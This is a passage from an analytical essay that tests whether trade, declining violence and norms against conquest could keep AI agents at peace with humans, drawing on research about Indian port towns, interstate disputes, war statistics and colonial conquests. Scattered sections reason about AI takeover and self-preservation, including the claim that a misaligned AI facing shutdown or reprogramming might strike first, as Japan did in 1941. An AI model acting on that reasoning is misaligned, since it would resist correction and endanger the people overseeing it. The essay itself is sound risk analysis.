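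Merchants might have chosen towns that were already tolerant. Jha tried to rule this out by using the medieval coastline, since a sheltered inlet attracts ships whatever the inhabitants are like. His full-sample estimate is again a reduction of about 25 points in the chance of any riot, but the standard error is 54 points, which makes the estimate too imprecise to settle much.

The timing is harder to explain by incentives alone. Muslims had lost their dominance of the sea trade by the early eighteenth century, yet between 1950 and 1995 the ports were still about half as prone to riots as similar towns. Jha argues that the ports had built institutions to protect the peace, and that these outlasted the trade. In Surat, the clerical leaders of the Bohras, a Muslim community descended from Hindu converts, steer members into trades their Hindu neighbours tend to avoid and pay for clinics that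 serve everyone. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away and with a similar share of Muslims, grew up as a seat of Muslim political power, where the two groups competed for patronage. In the Gujarat riots of 2002, it had 24 days of violence and more than 324 deaths.

Some of this inheritance is still incentive, since the groups continued to do different work. In a 2005 survey, Muslims made up about 18 per cent of the population in the port districts but nearly 40 per cent of the small traders. Some of the inheritance looks more like trust. When rumours linked the polio vaccine to the sterilisation of Muslim boys, Muslims in the port districts were as likely as their neighbours to have their children vaccinated, while Muslims in other towns were less likely. Agents without upbringing or community might keep the peace in response to the original incentive, but not for long after it had gone.

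Elsewhere, violence tends to follow when one of Jha's conditions fails. Chinese traders in Indonesia and South Asian traders in East Africa had valuable networks, but they ran them through family and community ties that kept competitors out, and small groups kept much of the profit. Some traders had reason to buy protection from local rulers. Jha notes that this gave the rulers a perverse incentive to allow an occasional pogrom, to remind the traders that they needed protection.

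Spanish rulers had long relied on educated Jewish administrators, but by the late fifteenth century many Jews had converted to Christianity, some by force, and the converts could do the same work. Jha thinks this helped cause the expulsion of the remaining Jews in 1492. Many of the exiles went to Salonica, in the Ottoman Empire, where they offered local Muslims links to the growing Atlantic economy that were otherwise unavailable. Enough of them arrived to compete with one another, and for the next four centuries the city had a reputation as the most tolerant place in Europe for Jews.

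## Whether trade keeps states from war

The rulers of the medieval ports could punish a rioter, but states have no ruler above them, so they are a closer match for AI agents that no court could restrain. Montesquieu nevertheless expected trade to lead states to peace.

### Angell and 1914

The British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer paid. The wealth of an industrial country consists largely of credit, contracts and working businesses, so a German army that looted the Bank of England would start a panic that also ruined German banks and exporters. Annexation wouldn't help, because the inhabitants would keep their property, as most had when Germany took Alsace-Lorraine in 1871. Angell added that investors trusted weak states more than strong ones, citing Belgium's 3 per cent bonds, which sold at 96 while Germany's sold at 82.

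The First World War began four years later, and people have often cited Angell since as the man who thought war had become impossible. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that he called war irrational, and blamed it on common but naive beliefs about power. He had already had to defend himself when war broke out in the Balkans, arguing in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912) that Ottoman rule there was itself a system of conquest, in a region remote from Europe's main economic development.

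The outbreak of war in 1914 showed that heavy trade does not rule out war. Britain was Germany's largest export market, and the two fought for four years. This did not refute Angell's claim that war doesn't pay, since the war cost Britain and France far more than they gained. But that claim could restrain only statesmen who believed it, and Angell wrote his book because he thought most did not.

Defenders of the trade thesis point out that the 1914 crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were less integrated into the world economy than Britain, France or Germany, and that alliances drew the others in. Serbia had once sent most of its exports to Austria-Hungary but found other buyers after a customs dispute that began in 1906. This defence is reasonable, but it means that trade gives a country little protection if its allies have less trade to lose.

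### Counting disputes

Because one war cannot show the average effect of trade, political scientists look at every pair of states in every year and test whether pairs that trade more have fewer military conflicts. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) covers 536,381 such pair-years from 1950 to 2000. The two states were in conflict in 2,390 of them, or 0.45 per cent.

States have fought fewer than 100 full-scale wars with each other since 1815, too few for reliable estimates. Most researchers instead count militarised disputes, which also include blockades, troop movements and border violations. Some count only the year in which a dispute starts. Wars with at least 1,000 military deaths made up about a fifth of the conflicts that Martin and colleagues counted.

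Researchers usually measure a country's dependence on a trading partner as the trade between them divided by the country's output. If A and B trade 10 a year, and A produces 100 and B 1,000, the trade is worth 10 per cent of A's output and 1 per cent of B's. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett use the lower figure, because the less dependent state is freer to start a fight.

In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) tested three influences over the years 1885 to 1992 that the philosopher Immanuel Kant had expected to bring lasting peace: democracy, trade and international organisations. All three lowered the risk of disputes between states. When the world as a whole traded more, the risk also fell for pairs of states that traded little with each other.

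Russett, Oneal and Davis, in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), estimated how trade and democracy affected the risk of a dispute between two states from 1950 to 1985. If the states' economic dependence on each other and the growth of their trade both rose by one standard deviation, a dispute became 38 per cent less likely. A dispute between two democracies was 35 per cent less likely than one between the baseline pair, and all the Kantian influences together cut the risk by 72 per cent.

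Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found that extensive interdependence made disputes between states more likely and had no effect on whether they went to war. Her data covered 14,341 pair-years between 1870 and 1938, with 270 disputes and 14 wars.

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Barbieri divided the trade between two countries by each country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett divided it by each country's output. A nearly closed economy that sells 1 per cent of its output abroad, all to one neighbour, is completely dependent by her measure and hardly dependent by theirs. Martin and colleagues also point out that Barbieri did not control for distance. Nearby countries trade more and fight more, so leaving distance out can make trade appear to cause conflict. Oneal and Russett answered her in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999),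 using data for 1950 to 1992, and again concluded that trade reduces conflict.

Treating every pair of states as a separate case can also count one war many times. If ten allies fight one enemy, the data show ten pairs at war. When Ward, Siverson and Cao accounted for such connections and for geography in *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* (2007), the Kantian variables lost most of their statistical power. Joint democracy was still associated with fewer disputes, but none of the variables helped much in predicting who would fight.

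### Whether peace causes trade

Merchants and investors avoid places where they expect a war, so peaceful pairs of states would trade more even if trade did nothing for peace. In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other together, and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that this result came from inadequate controls for distance and the size of countries, and that trade did reduce conflict once they added these controls. Because the estimated effect of trade on conflict depends on the choice of controls, it is not well established, even if the later analysis is better.

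Both sides of the debate usually assume that war interrupts trade, since otherwise a trading state would have nothing to lose. Levy and Barbieri (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, questioned this assumption and found that enemies often go on trading. Martin and colleagues found a larger effect. They estimate that a conflict cuts trade between the two countries by more than 35 per cent, and that this trade takes about 17 years to recover fully, while each country's trade with others hardly changes.

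The political scientist Erik Gartzke thinks the debate has focused on the wrong part of commerce. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) he attributed peace to economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign-policy interests. Development makes land less worth seizing. Open capital markets make threats more informative. Threatening war frightens investors away, so a leader who persists while money leaves the country shows his rival that he is serious, and the two can settle without fighting. When Gartzke and his co-authors tested these ideas, financial measures usually mattered, while trade had a marginal effect or none.

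Gartzke's mechanism addresses one of the main reasons bargaining fails, which is that each side exaggerates its strength. But it requires a market that both sides can watch and neither controls.

### Trade with each other and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues argue that trade can both prevent and encourage war. Trade between two countries gives them something to lose by fighting each other. When the two also trade with other countries, they depend less on each other and have less reason to make concessions in a dispute. To estimate the two effects, Martin and colleagues recalculated the yearly risk of conflict in 2000 as if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

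| | Under 1,000 km apart | 1,000 to 2,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 3.31% | 1.32% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.63% | 1.71% |
| Trade with other countries at its 1970 level | 1.93% | 1.01% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 2.74% | 1.21% |

Between 1970 and 2000, the growth in both kinds of trade raised the risk for close neighbours by about a fifth, from 2.74 to 3.31 per cent. Losing ten years of peaceful relations would have raised it by roughly as much.

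The evidence that trade between two countries lowers their risk of war is weaker than the evidence that trade with others raises it. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, trade with others still raised the risk, but trade with each other no longer had a clear effect. They attributed this to poor trade data for countries in conflict. The effect returned when they used instrumental variables, which are factors that change trade but should have no other connection with war. One was the lower tariffs that the European Union gives poor countries.

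In *Trade and War, Revisited* (2025), the economist Tadashi Ito reran the analysis for 1976 to 2014 and found that neither kind of trade had a significant effect on conflict four years later. He also reports an error in the tariff variable. It counts how many countries in a pair receive lower tariffs, so it can only be 0, 1 or 2, but the data contained values such as 5 and 8. The variable no longer worked after he corrected it. Ito counted only conflicts in which a state used force, so his rerun is not an exact repeat. When Martin and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own analysis, the benefit of trade between the two countries also lost statistical significance.

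In his preferred model, Ito found that trade does reduce disputes between democracies. Doubling trade lowered the chance of a dispute by about 0.05 percentage points a year, a reduction of roughly a tenth, since disputes occurred in only 0.44 per cent of his observations. Between two authoritarian states, trade had no detectable effect. Ito argues that this is because voters can punish a government that ruins a valuable relationship, whereas an autocrat has little reason to care.

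### Expectations and Japan in 1941

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders respond more to the trade they expect in the future than to the trade they have now. In the break-even example, trade worth 4 a year is worth 80 today, and an attack is worth 36. If the agent comes to believe there is a 10 per cent chance each year that its neighbour will end the trade for good, the trade is worth only 24. The agent should then attack, even though its current profits haven't changed.

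A country that depends on trade can also end up worse off when it is cut off than if it had never traded. A country that has built its industry and navy around imported oil suffers more from an embargo than one that never used any. Copeland therefore expects highly dependent states to be peaceful while they trust their suppliers and dangerous once they stop trusting them.

Japan is his theory's most famous case. It bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, whose secretary of state, Cordell Hull, had long maintained that free trade and lasting peace were inseparable. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. Japan had oil reserves for two years at most. Its leaders knew that American industry was far larger than theirs, but they expected Japan to grow weaker every month.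 In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

The theory explains the timing of this attack much better than the level of trade at the time does, but it explains the war as a whole less well. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, while it could still buy American oil, and the United States imposed the embargo in response to those conquests. Copeland connects Japan's earlier expansion to the tariffs and trade blocs of the 1930s. These barriers probably contributed, but other countries lost export markets in the Depression without invading their neighbours.

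### Ukraine

German governments had bought Russian gas for decades, partly because they hoped trade would moderate Russia's behaviour. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports, and the Union was Russia's largest trading partner. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

The easiest reply is that trade only lowers the risk of war, so one war can't refute the thesis. Another is that Russia and Ukraine no longer traded much by 2022. Ukraine sent about a quarter of its exports to Russia in the early 2010s and about a twentieth in 2021. But most of that fall came after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when the two economies were still closely connected, so it helps explain the full-scale invasion of 2022 but not the seizure of Crimea.

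The small trade losses that President Vladimir Putin expected may better explain Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. European countries had kept buying Russian gas after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so he had reason to expect the same again. When they did cut their purchases, China and India bought much of the oil that Europe gave up, which fits the argument that trade with others makes any one partner easier to lose. Ito, who began his study because of the war, thinks the type of government is what matters. Putin may also have wanted Ukraine so much that no loss of trade would have deterred him.

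These replies are plausible, but they make the thesis much narrower. Trade restrains an attacker who expects to lose it, cannot replace it, bears the loss himself and values it more than what he could seize. Jha found something similar in the Indian ports, where peace depended on Hindus being unable to copy or seize the Muslims' network.

### Trade as a weapon

A state can also coerce another that depends on it for trade. Albert Hirschman described this in 1945, in a book on how Nazi Germany had made itself the main customer of its south-eastern neighbours. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied the idea to modern networks. Payments, data and parts tend to flow through a few central points, and a state that controls one can spy on the traffic or cut others off. In 2012 SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments, disconnected Iranian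 banks under American and European pressure.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank reserves, and Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in motors and electronics. Governments now have reason to depend less on rivals. In Copeland's theory, reducing dependence could be prudent, since a state that depends on suppliers it distrusts has a motive for war. But in Martin and colleagues' model, it also removes a reason to compromise. Neither the theory nor the model supports the simple rule that more trade means more peace.

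### The weight the AI argument puts on these studies

Salib and Goldstein argue that repeated trade would keep humans and AI agents at peace. As support, they write that scholars of war generally find that economic interdependence makes conflict between nations less likely, and they cite Oneal and Russett and a 2007 article by Solomon Polachek. They also cite Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, for a count in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the reverse.

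This is a fair summary of the majority view in those years, but it is too confident. Schneider and Barbieri also reported that, under the newest formal models, trade should have a negligible effect on conflict or even increase it. Many of the studies in such a count analyse the same disputes, so they are not independent confirmations. All three works predate the published article by Martin and colleagues, the later arguments over cause and effect, and the invasion of Ukraine.

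Even if Oneal and Russett are right, the effect of trade is too small to rely on for preventing an AI takeover. Suppose two neighbours face a 3.31 per cent risk of conflict each year, and trade cuts it by 38 per cent, to about 2.05 per cent. If the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one conflict in 50 years falls from 81 to 65 per cent. Most such conflicts are minor, and states usually survive them, but trade would have to prevent even one successful AI takeover.

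The data also cover only disputes between recognised states, so they exclude the cases that matter most here, the colonial wars in which European powers overran peoples they did not recognise as states. The states in the data differ greatly in strength, but few could conquer the rest of the world if trade stopped restraining them.

Martin and colleagues' model has mixed implications for AI agents. Agents that traded heavily with one another would need humans less, much as a country with many trading partners depends less on any one of them. However, the model also predicts that worldwide trade deters worldwide wars, because an aggressor who fights everyone loses every partner. An AI that attacked all humans at once would lose all its human customers and suppliers, but it would keep its trade with other AIs. The prediction also can't be tested on data from 1950 to 2000, which include no world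 war.

Ito's result for authoritarian states is harder to apply to AI agents. Like an autocrat, an AI agent has no voters to answer to. But unlike many autocrats, an agent that traded on its own account would bear its losses directly, as a merchant does.

Copeland's theory supports Salib and Goldstein's argument better than the averages they cite. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law an AI company would want to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned AI, because a replacement closer to the company's goals would be worth more. Such an AI could expect little future trade, however profitable its present work, and like Japan in the autumn of 1941 it might prefer to act before it was too late. Enforceable contracts and property rights could improve its expectations, provided it believed humans would keep honouring them and would still have something it wanted to buy.

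## Whether violence and conquest have declined

Even if trade has done little to prevent wars, people may have become less violent for other reasons. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of almost every kind has fallen over the long run. But the separate records of killing in stateless societies, homicide, war deaths and the seizure of territory do not all follow the same trend.

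### Killing in societies without states

In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued against the belief that prehistoric people were mostly peaceful. He drew on skeletons with arrowheads in them, the remains of fortified villages and anthropologists' counts of killings, and estimated that a typical tribal society lost about 0.5 per cent of its people to war every year. Pinker's collection of non-state societies gave a similar average of 524 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Cirillo and Taleb estimated in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) that the Second World War killed about 73 million of the world's 2.3 billion people, which is roughly the same yearly rate over six years.

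The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Brian Ferguson think these averages are much too high. Ferguson objected that Pinker's list included too many burial sites known for violence. In 2013 Fry and Patrik Söderberg looked only at mobile foragers, because people lived that way for most of prehistory. They found records of 148 killings in 21 societies, nearly half of them among the Tiwi of northern Australia. Most had a single killer, and most arose from private quarrels, accidents or punishments within the group, which are not predation.

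Comparing death rates across societies of very different sizes is also misleading. A raid that kills three people in a band of 30 has killed a tenth of the band, and few wars have killed a tenth of a large state's population. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt argued in 2017 that population size explains the difference in war deaths between small societies and states better than any difference in violence does.

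Many non-state societies were probably more dangerous than most states are today. This is much less certain for most of prehistory, because few skeletons survive. Wounds on bones also rarely show whether the killer wanted land or revenge.

### Homicide

The record of European homicide is better. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected local estimates from coroners' rolls and court records and compared them with the likely population. By his figures, England had about 23 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and about 1 in the late twentieth. Italy's rate fell from about 56 to 1.5, though much of the fall came later than England's. Medieval population figures are rough, and modern surgeons save many people who would once have died of a stab wound. This makes the size of the decline uncertain, but it can hardly explain all of a twentyfold fall.

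Most explanations attribute much of the decline in violence to the growth of state power, so the decline is a poor guide to how agents behave when no state can restrain them. Violence has also fallen further in some places than in others. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people, and the rate in the Americas was about seven times Europe's.

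### Deaths in war

Most statistical work on war uses the Correlates of War data, which list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. The figures are less exact than they look. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China. Historians commonly put its dead at 20 million or more, mostly civilians and famine victims, while the project's separate list of civil wars records about 111,000 battle deaths, all from the later part of the fighting. *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter, 2020) mentions several wars between states that the data miss, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s.

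Researchers also disagree about whether to divide deaths by world population. Pinker does so because the result is closer to one person's risk of dying. By that measure, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is the worst atrocity on his list, ahead of both world wars. But his figure of 36 million dead relies on a fall in the imperial census, which may partly reflect a loss of census-takers. Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate is 13 million. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline, even if wars are as frequent and large as before.

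The trend is hard to establish mainly because wars differ so much in size. The median war in the data killed 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The death toll of any period therefore depends mostly on whether it includes one of the few enormous wars. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset illustrates the problem by supposing that Americans' heights varied in the same way, with the same average. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured them in random order could meet thousands of tiny people in a row and wrongly conclude that very tall people no longer existed.

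How much a calm period proves depends on how rare such wars were to begin with. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted about two systemic wars per century over the past 500 years, meaning wars that engulf the major powers. Cirillo and Taleb found an average of 93 years between conflicts that killed more than 5 million people. Clauset's model implies a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War about every 161 years. If such wars arrive at random and their frequency never changes, long gaps are common:

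| Kind of war | Average wait | Chance of 80 years without one | Calm years needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic war | 50 years | 20% | 150 |
| More than 5 million dead | 93 years | 42% | 279 |
| Battle deaths of the Second World War | 161 years | 61% | 482 |

Clauset tested more directly whether the scarcity of large wars after 1945 could be due to chance in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories that kept the starting dates of all 95 wars but drew their sizes at random from the whole record, so a war was as likely to be large after 1945 as before. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least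 as long and as free of large wars as the real one. By his estimate, the lower rate would have to continue for about another century before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). According to passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He found no significant change in how deadly wars were. In an interview in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated a chance of about 13 per cent that a war in the next century would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle, assuming 50 wars in that time.

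Small wars can grow into very large ones. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that a war's deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to drop to a tenth. Civil wars tended to become less deadly once they were very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further.

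War may still have declined. Large wars are so rare that a real decline would be hard to tell from luck, and Clauset accepts that he can exclude only a dramatic change. Other tests do find changes. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the sizes of all 95 wars rather than only the largest, and found that a change for the better most likely came in 1950. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan and colleagues, who did not assume any date or number of changes, found shifts around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. Some improvement after 1950 therefore seems likely, but the data are much too sparse to show that the risk of an enormous war has gone.

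Ordinary wars are more frequent, so a gap in them is more informative. Reiter wrote in 2020 that, apart from the undeclared fighting between Russia and Ukraine, there had been no war between states since 2003. He thought this was the longest such peace since before Napoleon, and wondered whether Pinker's claim of a decline had only been premature. Less than two years later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

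The Uppsala Conflict Data Program also counts smaller conflicts, with as few as 25 battle deaths a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its data begin in 1946. They range from Russia's war in Ukraine to the border clashes between Cambodia and Thailand listed in Africanews' *Interethnic conflicts* (2026). Including civil wars, 65 conflicts involved at least one state, also a record.

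Uppsala University estimates that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. About 76,500 died in deliberate attacks on civilians, above all in Sudan. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also uses Uppsala data but gives a total of more than 255,000. Both totals are below the 2022 peak of about 317,000 that Poleg charts from the Uppsala data. Either one amounts to about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, which is a tiny fraction of the rate in the Second World War but no longer supports the claim that war is steadily disappearing.

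### The seizure of territory

Death counts are a poor measure of conquest because a bloodless annexation adds nothing to them. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal instead counted "state deaths", in which a state loses control of its foreign policy to another. In her book *State Death* (2007), 66 of the 207 states that had existed since 1816 died. About 50 of these deaths were violent, and very few of the violent ones came after 1945. Her essay *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, but notes that the United States replaced the governments without taking the land.

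Mark Zacher, another political scientist, had found a similar change in the results of wars. Before 1945, about four in five wars over territory led to a transfer of territory, compared with about three in ten afterwards. In 2001 he attributed this decline to a norm of territorial integrity, which forbids states to change borders by force.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that earlier researchers had missed many small seizures. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained common. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Today, attackers more often seize a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hope the owner will not fight to get it back. Argentina tried this in the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Britain fought back. According to the Dickey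 Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's newer data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, and many of the wars since 1945 started because an attacker wrongly expected the owner not to fight.

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the economic or ethnic value of the land largely cannot explain these seizures, and that they often result from officers' hopes of promotion. If so, making trade more profitable than plunder would do little to stop them.

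Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke the pattern because it was an attempt to take a whole country, which is why RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier. After Russia failed to capture Kyiv, it declared four Ukrainian regions annexed, and it has held about a fifth of the country. Other recent cases are smaller or less clear:

- In 2023 Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh, which other states recognised as Azerbaijani, and more than 100,000 ethnic Armenians fled.
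- Venezuela held a referendum in December 2023 to claim the Essequibo region, about two-thirds of neighbouring Guyana.
- Israel moved troops into a demilitarised zone in southern Syria in December 2024.
- Rebels with Rwandan support captured Goma and Bukavu, the largest cities in the eastern Congo, in early 2025.
- Donald Trump refused in January 2025 to rule out force to gain Greenland or the Panama Canal, though a year later he said he would not use it against Greenland.

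None of these has eliminated a recognised state. But according to RealClearWorld, other powers will be more tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps what it took, especially if other countries recognise the new border.

### Why there has been no third world war

Nuclear weapons, American dominance, the United Nations Charter and a new system of world trade all arrived within a few years of 1945, so their effects are hard to separate, and any of them could explain a change-point around 1950.

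Nuclear weapons are the most convincing explanation of the peace between the great powers. A country that attacked a nuclear-armed rival would lose far more than it could gain, even if it won. The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to keep the peace without nuclear weapons, but there is no way to test this. Nuclear weapons also don't explain why weak states with neither a bomb nor a nuclear ally stopped disappearing. India and Pakistan have fought limited conflicts since both acquired nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear arsenal has also helped it hold Ukrainian land by making other countries unwilling to fight it directly.

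American power explains much of the peace in western Europe and East Asia, where the United States promised to defend its allies. The United States also led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Braumoeller found that international orders like the American-led one mostly keep the peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely. Their protection depends on what the leading power wants, as Denmark, an American ally, learned when the United States sought to acquire Greenland.

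Fazal credits the norm against conquest. Altman thinks most of the evidence for its effect disappears in his fuller data, because a rule against taking land should have reduced small seizures as well as large ones. To him, the pattern suggests that states have become wary of starting wars but are still willing to take land when they expect no fight. The norm may still help by making other governments readier to punish a large conquest, but then it works mainly through fear of punishment. Goettlich, in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, questions whether the post-war order produced the norm, and traces restraint about annexing land to nineteenth-century imperialism.

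Commerce may have helped to prolong the postwar peace, but it probably didn't begin it. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that exports made up about 8 per cent of world output in 1913, just before the First World War, and only about 5.5 per cent in 1950, near the start of the peace.

The idea that modern wealth is harder to seize has a similar problem, because Germany and Japan set out to conquer even though skilled labour and working businesses were already the main wealth of industrial countries in 1939. The idea does fit Iraq's choice of Kuwait as a target in 1990, since a conqueror can pump oil without the cooperation of many local people.

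Nuclear deterrence probably did the most to prevent a third world war, and American power, with some help from norms, did the most to protect small states. Both work only if someone can leave an attacker worse off for attacking. Neither would restrain an AI agent that could disarm its victims and that nobody else could punish.

### What a falling average can hide

No past conqueror has taken over the whole world. Coalitions undid the conquests of Napoleon, Hitler and Saddam Hussein because large powers survived to fight back. A takeover of the whole world would leave no powers to form such a coalition.

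Even for ordinary wars, the recorded average death toll is probably too low. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, which go back 2,000 years, killed more than 19 per cent of the world's population, but a larger one is possible. Allowing for that, they estimate that the true average for large conflicts is about twice the recorded one.

Suppose ordinary organised violence kills 3 people per 100,000 each year, as it did in 2025, and each year also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills everyone. Halving ordinary violence would save 1.5 lives per 100,000 people a year. The rare event would kill an average of 100 per 100,000 a year, but there would be a 92 per cent chance that 80 years of data did not include it.

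## Wealth gained by conquest and by trade under force

Colonial conquests are the best-documented cases of people using force against a weaker party when they could have kept trading with it. Counts of wars between states mostly leave these conquests out.

### Silver from Potosí

Spanish conquerors brought down the Inca empire in the 1530s, and in 1545 the Spanish began to mine silver at Potosí, a mountain in what is now Bolivia. According to *Free and Unfree Labour in the Colonial Andes* (Gil Montero, 2011), the Spanish depended at first on Andean smelters, who refined the rich ore in small furnaces. That gave the smelters some control over the silver, and they earned more from it than they could later.

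By the 1560s the rich ore at Potosí was running out. Mercury could extract silver from poorer ore, but the process needed mills and reservoirs. The viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, offered Spaniards cheap labour if they would build these, and he supplied it by expanding the mita, an Inca labour draft. In 1578 he required more than 14,000 Andeans from sixteen provinces to work at Potosí for less than the market wage. Output roughly quintupled by 1592.

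Draft workers carried ore up ladders in 45-kilogram sacks, and their quota was 25 sacks a day, or more than a tonne. A Spaniard who met the yearly party from Chucuito, on Lake Titicaca, estimated that it contained 7,000 people, including the workers' wives and children. About 2,000 went home. The others died, or stayed because they had no animals left for the two-month journey.

If a rough description from 1603 is right, fewer than a tenth of the Andean workers at Potosí that year were there under the labour draft, and most earned wages. But Spain demanded tribute from Andean men between 18 and 50, and many went to the mines to earn the silver to pay it. So although most of the labour was free by contract, conquest had created much of the need for wages. By the end of the colonial period, when mining was less profitable, draft workers made up nearly half the workforce. This suggests that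 force mattered most when the mines struggled to pay the market wage.

The mine owners gained, and so did the Spanish crown, which took a fifth of the silver. Philip II spent his share on wars and still stopped paying his creditors four times.

### Nutmeg from Banda

The people of the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, traded with the Dutch East India Company before becoming its victims. Their islands were the only place in the world that grew nutmeg and mace, according to *History Banda Islands*, a page by Het Scheepvaartmuseum, Amsterdam's maritime museum. The company had some of the powers of a state, including the right to wage war. Its directors had ordered an admiral to win the spice islands "either through negotiation or violence", as quoted in *The VOC Genocide* (Isnaeni, 2010).

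In a 1616 treaty, translated in *Treaties, Trade and Violence*, Bandanese leaders promised to sell their spices only to the Dutch East India Company. The treaty ruled out English, French, Javanese, Malay and Makassarese buyers by name. The company accused the islanders of breaking it, and in 1621 Governor-General Jan Pieterszoon Coen invaded. Ordinary trade had been profitable for the Dutch, but they could earn far more as the only sellers in Europe, which was impossible while the islanders chose their own customers.

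Many histories say that about 1,000 of 15,000 islanders survived on the islands. Hsu (2021), in *The Perkeniersstelsel*, a master's thesis based on the company's archives, disputes both figures. The 15,000 comes from a 1599 report and may include visiting merchants, while the 1,000 has no known source. Coen reported 1,200 people killed or captured, his governor on Banda reported 1,615, and other islanders fled. Hsu therefore doubts some scholars' description of the invasion as a genocide. But the officers' totals leave out anyone who starved or drowned while fleeing, and by Hsu's figures only about 1,900 people lived on the islands after the invasion.

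The invasion destroyed a society but very little of what the company wanted from it, which is the loss that counts in the break-even calculation. The nutmeg trees survived, and picking and drying nutmeg takes only a long forked pole, a basket, a knife and an oven. A child can do it, and one official estimated that the islands needed only about 2,000 workers. In 1622 the company shipped about a third more nutmeg than in 1638, when its slave plantations were well established.

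The same company had to behave differently where it could not replace its partners. Between 1622 and 1625 it drove Chinese traders out of Formosa, now Taiwan, to get deerskins more cheaply, but then could not collect enough without the traders. Its trade in Chinese sugar grew quickly only after 1635, when it stopped trying to buy directly from Fujian province and bought through the merchant Zheng Zhilong instead. Like the Muslim traders in the Indian ports that Jha studied, these Chinese merchants were protected because nobody could seize or copy their contacts.

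### Taxes from Bengal

The English East India Company went to Bengal to buy cloth. India had little use for British goods, so Britain paid for Indian textiles in silver and gold for much of the eighteenth century (Daunton, 2023, *Who Benefited from the British Empire?*). In 1757 the company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after local bankers and one of his generals turned against him. In October 1764 it beat the combined forces of the Mughal emperor, a later ruler of Bengal and the neighbouring state of Awadh.

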